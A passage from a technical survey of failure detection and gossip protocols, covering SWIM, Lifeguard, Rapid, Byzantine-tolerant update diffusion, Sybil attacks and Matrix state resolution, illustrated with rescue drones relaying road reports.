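Like peers, the enactors acted independently and relied on eventual consistency to correct temporary errors. But one planner wrote all the region's plans in a single sequence, so any two plans had a definite order. Every plan also had to go through Route 53, which could have refused an old one.

Rescue drones have neither advantage. When two drones report on a road concurrently, neither report is newer in the way that plan 145 is newer than plan 110, so storage cannot simply refuse one of them. Each drone can reject old reports for its own copy of the map, but an ambulance can still get its route from a drone with an older map.

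A dispatcher could take on Route 53's role by approving a route only if it used the dispatcher's latest road report. This would catch many outdated routes, but ambulances would have to reach the dispatcher before setting off, and the dispatcher's own information could be stale. Leases work only if every change to the data can be delayed until the lease runs out, as on a file server. They would not help much here, because a damaged building can fall across the road at any time.

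## Cluster membership: false reports that a machine has failed

A computer that its peers wrongly report as crashed can usually refute the report, and two protocols for computer clusters, SWIM and Lifeguard, depend on this. Every machine in a cluster keeps a list of the others that are running, so it can send requests to working machines and replace the copies of data that a crashed one held. The machines maintain these lists by checking one another and passing on the results.

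False reports are harmful because the cluster diverts traffic from a healthy machine and may start moving its data elsewhere. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) links several outages at Amazon and Microsoft to recovery procedures that kept starting again.

Failure detectors presume that a machine has crashed when it goes silent, but a slow machine can go silent too. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 methods of detecting failures and found that none was best in every setting. A detector that waits only briefly for a response produces false reports about slow machines, while a longer wait leaves crashed machines on the membership list. Habiba and Khan propose that AI agents should likewise suspect any agent that stays silent for a set number of gossip rounds. That rule could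 easily lead them to suspect an agent that is busy with a long task.

### One ping per period

In the traditional method, every machine regularly sends all the others a "heartbeat" message. With 1,000 machines, that makes 999,000 messages per round. Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, reduced the load by having each machine check only one other at a time:

1. **Direct probe.** In each period, a machine picks one other machine and sends it a ping. The target replies with an acknowledgement.
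2. **Indirect probe.** If no reply arrives within a typical round-trip time, the machine asks *k* others to ping the target and forward any reply. This avoids a congested link between the first two machines.
3. **Suspicion.** If there is still no reply by the end of the period, the machine marks the target as suspected and gossips the suspicion. The target stays on everyone's list, and other machines continue to ping it.
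4. **Refutation or removal.** If no refutation arrives before a timeout, the machine removes the target from its list and gossips that it has failed.

The gossip travels inside the pings and replies, so it adds no extra messages. On average, a machine sends one ping and answers one ping per period, however large the cluster is. Das and colleagues found that each machine sent about two messages per period in groups of up to 55. A cluster of 1,000 would therefore send about 2,000 messages per period when no probes fail.

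The time to the first suspicion does not depend on the size of the cluster either. If *n* machines choose targets at random, the chance that nobody pings a particular crashed machine in a given period is about 1/e, or 37%. Somebody pings it with a probability of 63%, so the expected wait is

1 / (1 − 1/e) = e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.6 periods.

With the two-second periods that Das and colleagues used, this is about three seconds. The suspicion timeout and the time for the news to spread add to the delay, and both grow with the logarithm of the cluster's size.

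Each machine pings every machine on its list in random order, then reshuffles the list and starts again. It therefore never goes more than 2*n* − 1 periods between two pings to the same target. If it instead picked a target at random each period, a crashed machine could go unprobed for much longer.

### How an accused machine answers

Accusations and refutations can arrive in any order, so the machines need a way to determine which is newer. SWIM gives every machine an incarnation number, which starts at zero and which only that machine may increase. In Perlman's routing design, each router likewise numbered only its own updates.

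Lecture slides from the University of Illinois summarise the rules. A message with a higher incarnation number overrides one with a lower number. If the numbers are equal, "suspected" overrides "alive". A report that a machine has failed overrides everything else. Suppose machine A gets no reply from machine B:

| Message about B | What happened | Effect on other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, 0 | B joined the cluster | They list B as alive |
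| Suspected, 0 | A got no reply | They mark B as suspected |
| Alive, 1 | B received the accusation and raised its number | They clear B |
| Suspected, 0 | A late copy of A's accusation arrives | They ignore it |
| Suspected, 1 | C gets no reply some time later | They mark B as suspected again |

Das and colleagues also let any machine that successfully pings B announce that B is alive. But Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) point out in *Lifeguard* that only B can raise its number, so in practice B has to refute the suspicion itself.

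This works well because B is the best source on whether B is running. An "alive" message from B shows that B was running when it sent the message, whereas a drone's report about a road depends on its camera. A wrong suspicion is also easy to withdraw, because B is still on the list and its data is still in place.

To test the suspicion step, Das and colleagues had 17 machines join a group one after another while the network randomly dropped 10% of all packets. The group settled at 12 members with the step and four without it. It settled at two in a basic version that lacked the step and also announced failures by a single broadcast.

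A short calculation explains why so many healthy machines dropped out. A ping and its reply both get through with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The four messages of an indirect probe all get through with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The experiment used one helper per indirect probe, so a probe of a healthy machine failed with probability

(1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.065.

With 17 machines each sending one probe per period, that is about one false failure report every two seconds. Three helpers would have reduced the rate to about one every 15 seconds. Suspicion gave a machine time to reply when another reported it as failed, but five of the 17 were still missing at the end.

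### When the accuser is the slow machine

HashiCorp, a software company, built its memberlist library on SWIM and uses it in Consul, a tool that tracks which services are running where. Some customers had more than 6,000 machines in a single group. In these groups, the reported status of healthy machines sometimes switched repeatedly between "failed" and "alive", even though the library included the suspicion step. The company's engineers traced this to machines too busy to process messages promptly, such as web servers during a burst of traffic or overloaded video converters.

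Suppose machine A is overloaded and reads its messages 30 seconds late. It pings B, which replies within a millisecond, but the reply waits in A's queue until A's timeout expires. A then suspects B. B refutes this at once, but the refutation waits in the same queue. A's suspicion timeout runs out after ten seconds, so A declares B failed and gossips this to the cluster, even though B, the network and every other machine have worked correctly.

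Dadgar and colleagues reproduced the problem on 100 virtual machines by running an extreme workload on some of them for five minutes. One overloaded machine was enough to cause some false reports. When four were overloaded, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times.

Earlier failure detectors adjusted their timeouts to recent network delays, but Dadgar and colleagues found none that accounted for slowness in the machine doing the checking.

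### Making a slow machine accuse less

Lifeguard adds three mechanisms to SWIM. The first is a counter from 0 to 8, on which each machine keeps a rough score of its own health:

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | −1 |
| A probe fails | +1 |
| The machine has to refute a suspicion about itself | +1 |
| A helper in an indirect probe does not report back | +1 |

The last event required a new message. If a helper has heard nothing from the target after 80% of the timeout, it reports this to the machine that asked. If these reports don't arrive either, the fault probably lies with the machine that asked or its connection, not with the target.

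A machine normally sends a ping every second and waits half a second for the reply. Lifeguard multiplies both times by the counter plus one, so at the maximum count of 8, the machine pings every nine seconds and waits 4.5 seconds. Successful probes lower the counter.

The second mechanism replaces the fixed suspicion timeout with one that starts long and shortens as other machines report the same suspicion:

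timeout = max( Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(*C* + 1) / log(*K* + 1) )

*C* is the number of independent suspicions received from other machines since this suspicion began. *K*, normally 3, is the number needed to reduce the timeout to its minimum. Debian's copy of memberlist's test file *suspicion_test.go* checks that a repeated accusation from the same machine does not count.

The minimum is α × log₁₀ *n* × the normal ping interval, and the maximum is β times the minimum, where operators can choose α and β. For 100 machines, a one-second interval, α = 5 and β = 6, the minimum is 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 seconds and the maximum is 60. One confirmation gives 60 − 50 × log 2 / log 4 = 35 seconds. The full set is:

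| Confirmations (*C*) | Timeout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 seconds |
| 1 | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 20.4 seconds |
| 3 or more | 10 seconds |

In the example above, no other machine suspects B, so A's timeout stays at 60 seconds and A reads the refutation after 30. If B had really crashed, other machines' pings would have failed too, and their suspicions would soon have cut A's timeout to ten seconds, the same as before. The logarithm makes the first confirmation shorten the timeout most, because that confirmation is the best sign that A is receiving messages on time.

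The third mechanism, the Buddy System, ensures that any ping to a suspected machine also includes the accusation. Under SWIM, the accusation has to share message space with other gossip, so the accused machine may receive it late.

### What the experiments measured

Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 copies of Consul on one large virtual machine. They blocked all messages to and from between 1 and 32 of them at once, for periods ranging from an eighth of a second to 33 seconds. In one set of tests the blocks came and went for about two minutes. With α = 5 and β = 6, they counted how often any copy marked an undisturbed one as failed:

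| Version | False reports at all copies | False reports at undisturbed copies |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| SWIM with the health counter | 229,574 | 436 |
| SWIM with the variable timeout | 10,174 | 89 |
| SWIM with the Buddy System | 318,935 | 591 |
| Lifeguard (all three) | 5,193 | 25 |

Lifeguard cut both counts by more than 98%, and the variable timeout alone achieved most of that reduction. The Buddy System more than halved the false reports at undisturbed copies but did little to reduce the total, because a faster refutation does not help a machine that cannot read it.

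Lifeguard detected blocked machines almost as quickly as SWIM. The median time to the first failure report was 12.44 seconds with SWIM and 12.45 with Lifeguard, and the slowest 1% of detections took about a second longer with Lifeguard. The minimum suspicion timeout, which is 10.5 seconds for 128 machines, accounts for most of the median. Lifeguard sent 11% more messages but 2% less data.

Operators can give up some of the reduction in false reports to detect failures sooner. With α = 2 and β = 2, the median detection time falls to 6.6 seconds, and false reports at undisturbed copies are still 69% below SWIM's level. But the total is only 2% lower, because slow machines again have too little time to read refutations. HashiCorp chose α = 4 as the new default. Its *Making Gossip More Robust with Lifeguard* describes this setting as 20% faster than before, with a twentieth of the false reports.

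These counts treat every failure report about a blocked copy as correct, even though the copy had not crashed and would soon recover. The tests also used one machine's internal network, with no lost packets and all the blocks starting and stopping together. In the more realistic test on 100 separate virtual machines, Lifeguard produced no false reports until 16 machines were overloaded, and none at healthy machines until 32 were. HashiCorp's *Gossip Protocol*, a page of Consul's documentation, claims that Lifeguard "completely resolves" the problem, but the company's own figures still include false reports.

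### Machines that half work

Machines that really are faulty can also use refutation to stay in the cluster. Suresh and colleagues tested memberlist with 1,000 processes. Their version probably included Lifeguard, since HashiCorp had added much of it in 2016. They made ten processes repeatedly lose all incoming packets for 20 seconds and then recover for 20 seconds. Memberlist never removed all ten, and the membership lists kept changing. It also failed to permanently remove processes that were losing 80% of their packets. Under such conditions, a process can occasionally get a refutation through, which clears it until the next accusation.

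Their own system, Rapid, does not allow refutations. Ten observers watch each process, and an observer cannot withdraw a report that the process is unreachable. Processes propose a removal once nine observers have reported the same process, but wait if any other process has between three and eight reports against it. If fewer than three-quarters of the cluster then agree on the same list of removals, a slower voting procedure decides. Rapid removed the faulty processes in both tests. In a cluster with simple crashes, it reacted about ten seconds later than memberlist because its observers take several measurements before they report.

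Suresh and colleagues also cut the connection between two servers in a working database. The database's original failure detector repeatedly removed and restored one of them, which reduced throughput by 32%. Rapid removed neither server, because fewer than three observers reported a problem.

### A machine that cannot reply

A machine cut off from the network cannot receive accusations that it has failed or send refutations. If a drone flies behind a hill, for example, the other machines cannot reach it and may wrongly conclude that it has crashed. If the drone stays there long enough, no suspicion timeout can distinguish its lost connection from a crash.

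Under SWIM's rules, a failure report overrides every "alive" message, whatever its incarnation number, so the drone could not refute the report even after it came back. By contrast, HashiCorp's *memberlist* (2026), the current documentation for the memberlist library, describes a setting that keeps gossip going to "dead" machines for a while, so a machine that has come back can still refute the report.

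The drone cannot reach anyone either, so it gets no confirmations and waits the maximum time before declaring the others failed. The documentation recommends a maximum long enough for a struggling machine to recover, but short enough for an isolated one to update its list eventually.

If the network splits in half, confirmations make the problem worse. Every machine in one half finds the other half silent, so each suspicion quickly collects three confirmations and the timeout drops to its minimum. The confirmations come from different machines but have the same cause, the broken link. Both halves can keep working and will merge their lists when the link returns, but by then each may have appointed its own dispatcher for the same ambulance. Consul uses a separate agreement protocol among a few servers when it needs a single consistent list.

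### A machine that lies

Neither SWIM nor Lifeguard protects against a member that lies. A single machine can gossip that B has failed, and under SWIM's original rules B cannot overturn this. A lying member can also keep a crashed machine on the list by announcing, with ever higher incarnation numbers, that the machine is alive, because only convention reserves those numbers for their owner. Under Lifeguard, a lying member could send three accusations under three different names and shorten every member's timeout.

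Memberlist can encrypt its messages with a secret key, which keeps outsiders from joining. But all members share the key, so encryption does not stop one member from writing messages in another's name. Signatures would prevent that, though a machine could still sign a false report that another machine has failed.

Fireflies, an earlier membership protocol, allows for members that lie. As Suresh and colleagues describe it, an accused machine has a fixed time to refute an accusation, and can announce that a particular monitor should no longer accuse it. According to Dadgar and colleagues, Fireflies assumes that every correct machine processes its messages on time, which HashiCorp's customers could not guarantee.

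## Accepting a report only after several peers confirm it

Lifeguard counts confirmations to decide how soon to declare a silent member failed, but it assumes the members sending them are honest. Under a stricter rule that also guards against lying members, an agent ignores a report until *t* different peers have sent it. If fewer than *t* agents in the whole network are faulty, at least one of those peers must be honest.

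*On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, 1999) gave the first analysis of gossip in which a peer accepts a report only after several others confirm it. This rule keeps out all invented reports, but it can make true ones spread very slowly.

### Why no invented report gets through

The three designed their protocol for Fleet, a storage system meant to survive attackers who control some of its servers. A client sends each update to a limited group of servers, which then spread it to the rest in the background. The analysis makes four assumptions:

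- Fewer than *t* servers are faulty, but those may do anything.
- At least *t* correct servers receive each genuine update directly.
- Every other correct server accepts an update, and starts passing it on, only after *t* different servers have sent it.
- A server can always tell which server a message came from.

If the faulty servers invent an update, the first correct server to accept it must have received it from *t* different servers. All of those servers must be faulty, because correct servers pass on only what they have accepted, and no correct server had accepted this update before. This contradicts the first assumption, that fewer than *t* servers are faulty. The journal version of the paper, *Diffusion without false rumors* (2003), gives essentially this argument in its abstract. Sending the invented update repeatedly doesn't help, since each server counts only once.

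The second assumption is needed because faulty servers may stay silent. If only *t* − 1 correct servers have a genuine update, the other servers may never accept it.

This is a serious restriction for rescue drones. With *t* = 5, the only drone to see a blocked road cannot convince any other drone, because the rule rejects a report from a single witness whether it is true or false. The rule also makes stale reports harder to correct. Suppose five drones saw rubble on the road at nine o'clock and their report has reached every drone. If one drone sees at ten that the road is clear, the others will not accept its correction until four more drones have seen the same thing, and they are all avoiding the road because of the old report.

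### What confirmation costs in time

Let α be the number of correct servers that receive the update directly, and let each server send at most *F* messages per round. Write α*ₖ* for the number of correct servers that have accepted the update after *k* rounds, so α₀ = α. Each new acceptance uses up at least *t* messages, and the servers that have accepted by round *j* send at most *F*α*ⱼ* messages in the next round. Therefore

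α*ₖ* ≤ α + (*F*/*t*)(α₀ + α₁ + … + α*ₖ*₋₁).

Going from *k* to *k* + 1 adds (*F*/*t*)α*ₖ* to the right-hand side. Since α*ₖ* is no larger than the right-hand side already was, each round multiplies the limit by at most 1 + *F*/*t*. This gives

α*ₖ* ≤ α(1 + *F*/*t*)*ᵏ*.

With *t* = 1 and *F* = 1 the limit doubles each round, as in ordinary gossip. With *t* = 5 it grows by only 20%. For 100 servers, six of which start with the update, reaching everyone takes at least 5 rounds when *t* = 1, 7 when *t* = 2, 10 when *t* = 3 and 16 when *t* = 5. In general the delay is at least (*F* being the messages per round)

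(*t*/*F*) ln(*n*/α)

rounds, whatever method the servers use to choose whom to contact.

This limit assumes that no messages are wasted, but random gossip wastes most of its early ones. If six of 1,000 drones have a report, *t* = 5, and each of the six calls one random drone per round, another drone accepts the report only after five of the six have called it. Each has a 1 in 999 chance of calling it in any round. By my binomial calculation, the expected number of new acceptances reaches one only after about 200 rounds. Without a threshold, a single drone's report reached 999 of the 1,000 drones in 17 rounds.

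Malkhi and colleagues divide the process into two phases. In the first, only the initial holders send the report, and the other servers slowly collect copies. In the second, servers that have newly accepted the report also send it, and the number of acceptances grows exponentially. The first phase takes most of the time. With random gossip, gaining the first α new acceptances takes as long, up to a constant factor, as reaching every server.

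Giving the update to more servers at the start shortens the delay. The smallest initial group proposed for Fleet is √(2*tn*), which is 100 for 1,000 servers and *t* = 5. The expected number of new acceptances then passes one in the eighth round instead of the 200th, but the client has to contact 100 servers for every update.

Another remedy is to make copies of an update more likely to reach the same servers. Tree-Random arranges the servers in a binary tree of blocks, each containing 4*t* servers. Each server sends only to the root block and the two blocks below its own, so servers in those blocks soon collect *t* copies. But each server in the root block receives about *nF*/(12*t*) messages per round, or 17 in this example. In simulations with *t* = 16, Tree-Random was much faster than random gossip when only 17 servers started with the update. With √(2*tn*) initial holders, random gossip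 was faster at every realistic size.

Some trade-off between delay and load is unavoidable. If the initial holders could be any α of the *n* servers, a server that hears from *S* others can expect only about *S*α/*n* of them to be holders. It needs *t*, so *S* must be about *tn*/α. A server hears from at most as many others as the number of rounds times the messages it receives per round, so

delay × load ≥ constant × *tn*/α.

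The formal result requires *t* to be larger than 2 log *n*, or about 20 for 1,000 servers. With *t* = 20 and 40 initial holders, *tn*/α is 500. If we ignore the constant, a server that receives ten messages per round has to wait 50 rounds. *Efficient update diffusion in Byzantine environments* (Malkhi, Rodeh and colleagues, 2001) presents a faster protocol that sometimes beats the known limits by using extra information available in some practical settings.

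### When agents can reach only their neighbours

The discussion so far assumes that any agent can contact any other. Drones with short-range radios have to rely on relays, so a few lying agents in key positions can cut off part of the network.

Maurer and Tixeuil, in *Limiting Byzantine Influence in Multihop Asynchronous Networks*, summarise Dolev's classic result that agreement despite *k* liars is possible if and only if there are at least 3*k* + 1 agents and the network stays connected after the loss of any 2*k* of them. The connectivity requirement means that any two agents have 2*k* + 1 routes between them with no relay in common. If a report is sent along all of these routes, the liars can spoil at most *k* copies, so the majority arrive correct. With only 2*k* routes, half the copies could be false and the receiver could not tell which half.

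Few large networks have that many separate routes. In a grid whose edges wrap around, each agent has four neighbours, so the network can tolerate only one liar, whatever the size of the grid. Dolev's method also requires every agent to know the full map of the network, although later work removed that requirement.

Certified propagation, which Koo proposed for radio networks in 2004, needs only local information. It assumes that the source is honest and that no honest agent has more than *f* lying neighbours. An agent accepts a report if it comes directly from the source or if *f* + 1 neighbours have sent it. The total number of liars can be large if they are spread out.

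Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari (2012), in *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults*, proved exactly which networks this works in. The condition covers every set of liars that the assumption permits and every way of dividing the remaining agents into two groups, with the source in the first. In each case, someone in the second group must be able to hear either the source or at least *f* + 1 members of the first group. If the first group consists of the agents that have already accepted the report, this guarantees that another agent can accept it next. If the condition fails for some division, the report may not spread from the first group to the second.

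In a line of drones along a valley, with *f* = 1 and the source at one end, a report travels the whole way if each drone hears the three before it, because at least two of those are honest. If each hears only two, a single liar leaves the next drone with one honest neighbour, and the report stops. *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* (2018) gives the general version, that it is sufficient for each agent to hear 2*f* + 1 earlier agents. A computer can check this quickly, whereas the exact condition involves checking every possible placement of the liars.

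A network can comfortably satisfy Dolev's condition and still fail this one. Suppose there are two teams of ten drones, and each drone can reach its nine teammates and one partner in the other team. Any two drones have ten separate routes between them, enough to cope with four liars. But if the drones merely count neighbours with *f* = 1, one liar can block a report. Suppose the source is in the first team and its partner is the liar. Every other drone in the second team needs to hear the report from two neighbours but hears it only from its own honest partner, so the second team never accepts it.

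The property *r*-robustness describes this weakness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The network of two teams is only 1-robust, because no agent has more than one contact in the other team. Robustness also matters when agents start with different values and try to agree on one, because two groups with few outside contacts could each dismiss the other's values as possible lies and never agree.

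For agents that don't know how many liars to allow for, Tseng and colleagues suggest running certified propagation with every possible threshold at once and keeping the answer from the highest threshold that produces one. A threshold that is too high can leave an agent without an answer, but it cannot produce a wrong one. The network must still be able to tolerate the actual number of liars, and agents must wait *n* rounds before deciding.

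Maurer and Tixeuil accept that a few honest agents may lose reliable contact. Their protocol defines many overlapping zones on the network. When a message enters a zone, the agents on the zone's border authorise it to leave again. If a liar inside the zone invents a message from someone outside, the border agents block it because it never entered. This limits how far lies spread in sparse networks, as long as liars do not also control the borders.

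### One party with many names

All these rules count peers, so they fail if one attacker can pose as several. Douceur, who named this the Sybil attack, argues in *The Sybil Attack* that a large network cannot prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities.

One possible defence is to make every new peer prove that it has its own computer, for example by solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest peer, so an attacker with 50 times that peer's computing power can solve 50 puzzles in the time allowed and join under 50 names. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise even a weak computer can pass them one after another and collect any number of names.

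Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve this. Suppose a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it. An attacker who gets five false names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get several names accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can present a different name to each of 20 groups of five, and each group will vouch for the name it tested, giving the attacker 20 identities.

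Malkhi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed list of servers that can recognise one another. A rescue agency could do the same by giving each drone a key before launch. This would be harder if volunteers' drones could join during the search, because someone would have to check that each new key belonged to a different operator.

### What signatures can replace

Confirmation by several peers can serve two purposes, and signatures replace it for only one of them, which is verifying who issued a message. One copy of an order with the dispatcher's signature is enough to show that the dispatcher issued it, whoever relayed it. The order can then spread as fast as ordinary gossip, and a single honest route can deliver it.

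Malkhi and colleagues avoided signatures because they wanted a guarantee that held even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and because signatures required key management and a lot of computation. Maurer and Tixeuil likewise point out that signatures presuppose a trusted way to distribute keys. The computation matters less on modern hardware, but somebody still has to manage the keys.

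A signed report can be mistaken, so the receiver still needs sightings from several drones to judge whether the road is really blocked. But signatures make these sightings much quicker to collect, because relays can pass on each signed sighting immediately instead of waiting for *t* copies. A receiver accepts the report once it has five sightings with different signatures. However, unconfirmed reports, including false ones, also travel through the whole network and use up bandwidth.

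### Why the sources must be independent

Five signatures from five drones are still weak evidence if all five use the same faulty image-recognition software. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that three sources are all wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance that all three rely on the same bad source, such as an outdated map, and are wrong together. The chance becomes

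0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%,

which is about 50 times higher. More sources barely help:

| Number of sources | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with a 5% chance of a shared bad source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The first row shows that the shared source also makes each individual source less accurate, but that is not the main reason for the difference. If each source's overall error rate stays at 10% and half of that comes from the shared source, the figure for three sources is still 5.0%.

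Raising the threshold also rejects more true reports. If three independent drones are each right 90% of the time, all three will report a real blockage only 73% of the time. Requiring only two of the three to agree raises this to 97%, but it also raises the chance of accepting a false report from 0.1% to 2.8%.

Matching reports from several peers often share a cause. Sensor networks can count one reading twice when it arrives by two routes, and different language models can make the same mistakes.

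An agent can even confirm its own mistake. In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026) study honest agents that each start with one value, 0 or 1, and call one another to exchange everything they have. At most one transmission error occurs. In one example, B's value is garbled on its way to A. A passes the wrong value to C and D, and both later repeat it back, so A has received the same wrong value from all three other agents. If A remembers only its last call with each agent, it finds no conflict. With a full record of its calls, A could work out that C and D were repeating what it had told them.

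Since only one error can occur, two matching copies that arrive independently must be correct. If the first two copies differ, a third will match the correct one. Cignarale and colleagues expect this to extend to *f* errors, where an agent would need *f* + 1 matching copies and might have to make 2*f* + 1 calls to get them. The guarantee depends on a firm limit on the number of errors. If each message instead has some probability of being wrong, no number of copies gives certainty.

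Every agent can have a complete set of values with no conflicts while some of the values are wrong. In one example, A passes on a garbled value from B and later corrects its own copy by calling B twice more, but C and D keep the wrong value. If every pair of agents keeps calling, they all eventually learn the correct values, because each agent always has its own value right and can be asked again. This doesn't apply to reports about a road, because no agent is always right about the road.

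### Finding the liars

A threshold lets agents ignore liars without knowing who they are. But it stops working once there are *t* liars, so identifying and removing them would be useful. Van den Berg and Gattinger (2020) found in *Dealing with Unreliable Agents in Dynamic Gossip* that cutting suspects off too early can make this harder.

In their model, agents exchange phone numbers as well as secrets, and an unreliable agent sometimes gives the wrong value for its own secret. Other agents can expose it by comparing the values it gave them. To save calls, an agent may call only those whose secrets it does not yet have.

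Suppose A and B are reliable, C is not, and only B starts with phone numbers, for A and C. Only one sequence of calls exposes C:

1. B calls C, which lies about its secret and learns A's number.
2. C calls A and tells the truth.
3. B calls A, and they discover that C gave them different values.

If nobody accepts calls from C, the second step cannot happen. B could call A first, and then each could call C and hear a different value. But A and B already have each other's secrets, so they cannot call each other again under the protocol to compare the values.

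The result depends heavily on that restriction, since A and B would find the mismatch if they could call each other twice. This result is a good reason to let agents recheck information, but a weaker argument against blocking in general. Van den Berg and Gattinger also give an example in which agents block a liar only after catching it, then pass on the evidence, and everyone identifies the liar.

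Blocking a liar can still harm honest agents. If a reliable agent's only contact is the liar, blocking the liar cuts both off from the network. Van den Berg (2018), in *Unreliable Gossip*, adds that a liar may be isolated from most of the network while an agent still in contact with it continues to believe it.

A lying agent can also falsely report that another agent is unreliable. Van den Berg's thesis considers a "see for yourself" rule, under which agents accept second-hand information but not second-hand distrust. If B tells A that C is unreliable, A calls C and checks. Identifying real liars probably takes longer under this rule, but B can no longer make A distrust an honest agent with a single call.

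## Matrix chat rooms: shared history when some servers lie

Confirmation thresholds work only if the number of lying peers is limited. In Matrix, an open protocol for chat rooms, that number has no limit, because anyone can start a server and join a public room. Matrix's users include the French government, Mozilla and the German armed forces, according to *Analysis of the Matrix Event Graph Replicated Data Type* (2020).

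Each user has an account on one server, and every server with a member in a room keeps its own copy of the room's history. The history includes messages and records of who belongs to the room, who may moderate it and who is banned. There is no master copy, so a room survives the loss of any one server. But each server must work out for itself which changes are valid.

### Events that point backwards

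Matrix calls everything that happens in a room an event, whether it is a message, a new room name or a ban. Under *Room Version 12*, the specification for rooms in the format introduced in August 2025, each event carries:

- the sender's name and a signature from the sender's server
- the time on that server's clock
- the identifiers of up to 20 earlier events, the most recent ones the server had
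- the identifiers of up to ten events that give the sender the right to do this, such as the one in which the sender joined.

An event's identifier is a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Finding two different events with the same hash is practically impossible. Nobody can alter an old event unnoticed, because its hash would change and later events would no longer point to it.

The links also show the order of events. An event came later than any event its links lead back to, and two events are concurrent if neither leads back to the other.

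### Two updates with one number

Version vectors also detect concurrent updates, but only if every agent counts honestly. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, show how one liar can defeat them. Suppose server Q sends one report to P and a different one to R, and numbers both as its first update:

| Server | Report it has from Q | Version vector (P, Q, R) |
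|---|---|---|
| P | "Road open" | 0, 1, 0 |
| R | "Road blocked" | 0, 1, 0 |

P's and R's vectors match, so neither server sends the other anything. They will never find the difference, however often they repeat the comparison. Q's signature does not help, because it is valid on both reports and nobody compares the two.

Now suppose the servers name reports by their hashes, and "road open" has the hash 7c1 while "road blocked" has e09. P tells R that its latest report is 7c1, and R replies that its latest is e09. Each asks for the report it lacks, so both end up with the same two reports. They can see that Q signed both and that neither follows the other. This exposes Q's equivocation, but P and R still don't know whether the road is open.

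Longer histories work the same way. Two servers exchange the hashes of their latest events, request any events they lack, and then request the missing predecessors until they reach events they both have. A server accepts an event only once it has that event's whole history.

This can take many round trips after a long separation, so Kleppmann and Howard add a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the events a server has gained since the last exchange. The other server can then send most of the missing events at once. In a simulation with four servers, 96.7% of exchanges took a single round trip, and the overhead was about one kilobyte. All four servers were honest, but Kleppmann and Howard don't expect dishonest servers to change the results fundamentally.

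### Rules that hold with any number of liars

Kleppmann and Howard call their guarantee Byzantine eventual consistency. Under it, all honest servers eventually apply the same updates and reach the same state, each update comes from the server named as its author, and the application's rules always hold. The guarantee holds without an honest majority, even for two honest servers among a thousand dishonest ones, so an attacker can't break it by joining under many names.

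Kleppmann and Howard prove that a rule can be guaranteed despite lying servers if and only if it is invariant-confluent, meaning that honest servers can keep it without coordination. A rule against negative balances is not invariant-confluent, because two servers can each pay 80 from an account that holds 100. Asking other servers first does not help if they lie. Suppose P and R are the only honest servers and messages between them are very slow. The system has to keep working when one server is unreachable, so each must eventually decide without hearing from the other. The lying servers hide R's withdrawal from P and P's from R, so both pay.

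A cryptocurrency therefore has to limit the number of liars or make false identities expensive. Many applications need such protection for only a few of their operations. An auction, for example, can collect bids without it and use a stricter protocol only to decide the winner.

Another way to keep IDs unique without coordination is to make each ID the hash of the update that created it.

The guarantee assumes that honest servers can reach one another, directly or through other honest servers. If P and R can communicate only through lying servers, those servers can withhold everything. Otherwise a lying server can delay an event but not suppress it, because once one honest server has the event, the other honest servers will get it too. Honest servers also ignore updates that break a declared rule. But no such rule covers whether a road is blocked, so they will deliver a signed false report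 to everyone.

### A moderator who acts while being removed

Permissions are harder to handle than bids, because taking away someone's rights can invalidate what they have already done. In the terms of the CALM theorem, removal is non-monotonic. Jacob and Hartenstein (2025) explain in *Eventually Consistent Access Control* that if Matrix coordinated before each removal, it would stop working when servers lost contact. Matrix instead accepts that removals sometimes undo earlier events.

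In *Improving the security of the federation protocol*, Dougal (2025), one of Matrix's original engineers, gives the example of a room where Alice is the administrator and Bob is a moderator. Bob renames the room from "Search" to "Search North" while Alice, on another server, removes him, and neither server has received the other's event. If every server judged events in order of arrival, those that received the rename first would permanently show "Search North" and the rest would permanently show "Search".

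Matrix prevents this with an algorithm called state resolution. Every server sorts the disputed events into the same order and replays them, skipping any that the sender had no right to make at that point. Slightly simplified, the order is:

1. Events that can take away rights come first, together with the disputed events they depend on. An event never comes before one that authorises it. Otherwise, the sender with more power goes first, then the earlier timestamp, then the smaller identifier.
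2. All other events follow, starting with those based on older permissions. Timestamps and then identifiers break ties.

The servers therefore process Alice's removal of Bob before the rename, and they skip the rename because Bob is no longer a member. On servers that had already shown "Search North", the name changes back. If Alice's server had received the rename before she removed Bob, her event would have pointed back to it and the new name would have stood.

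The same order protects the room if Bob cheats. His server could receive the removal and then create a rename that points only to events from before the removal. This is called backdating, and Jacob and Hartenstein note that nobody can distinguish it from a slow network. Bob gains nothing by it, because servers skip the rename in either case. However, if Bob renamed the room in good faith, he loses the change too.

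A server can be certain that Bob was allowed to rename the room at the point in history where his event is attached, because the events before that point are fixed. But a concurrent removal may arrive later and cancel the rename.

### How old permissions came back

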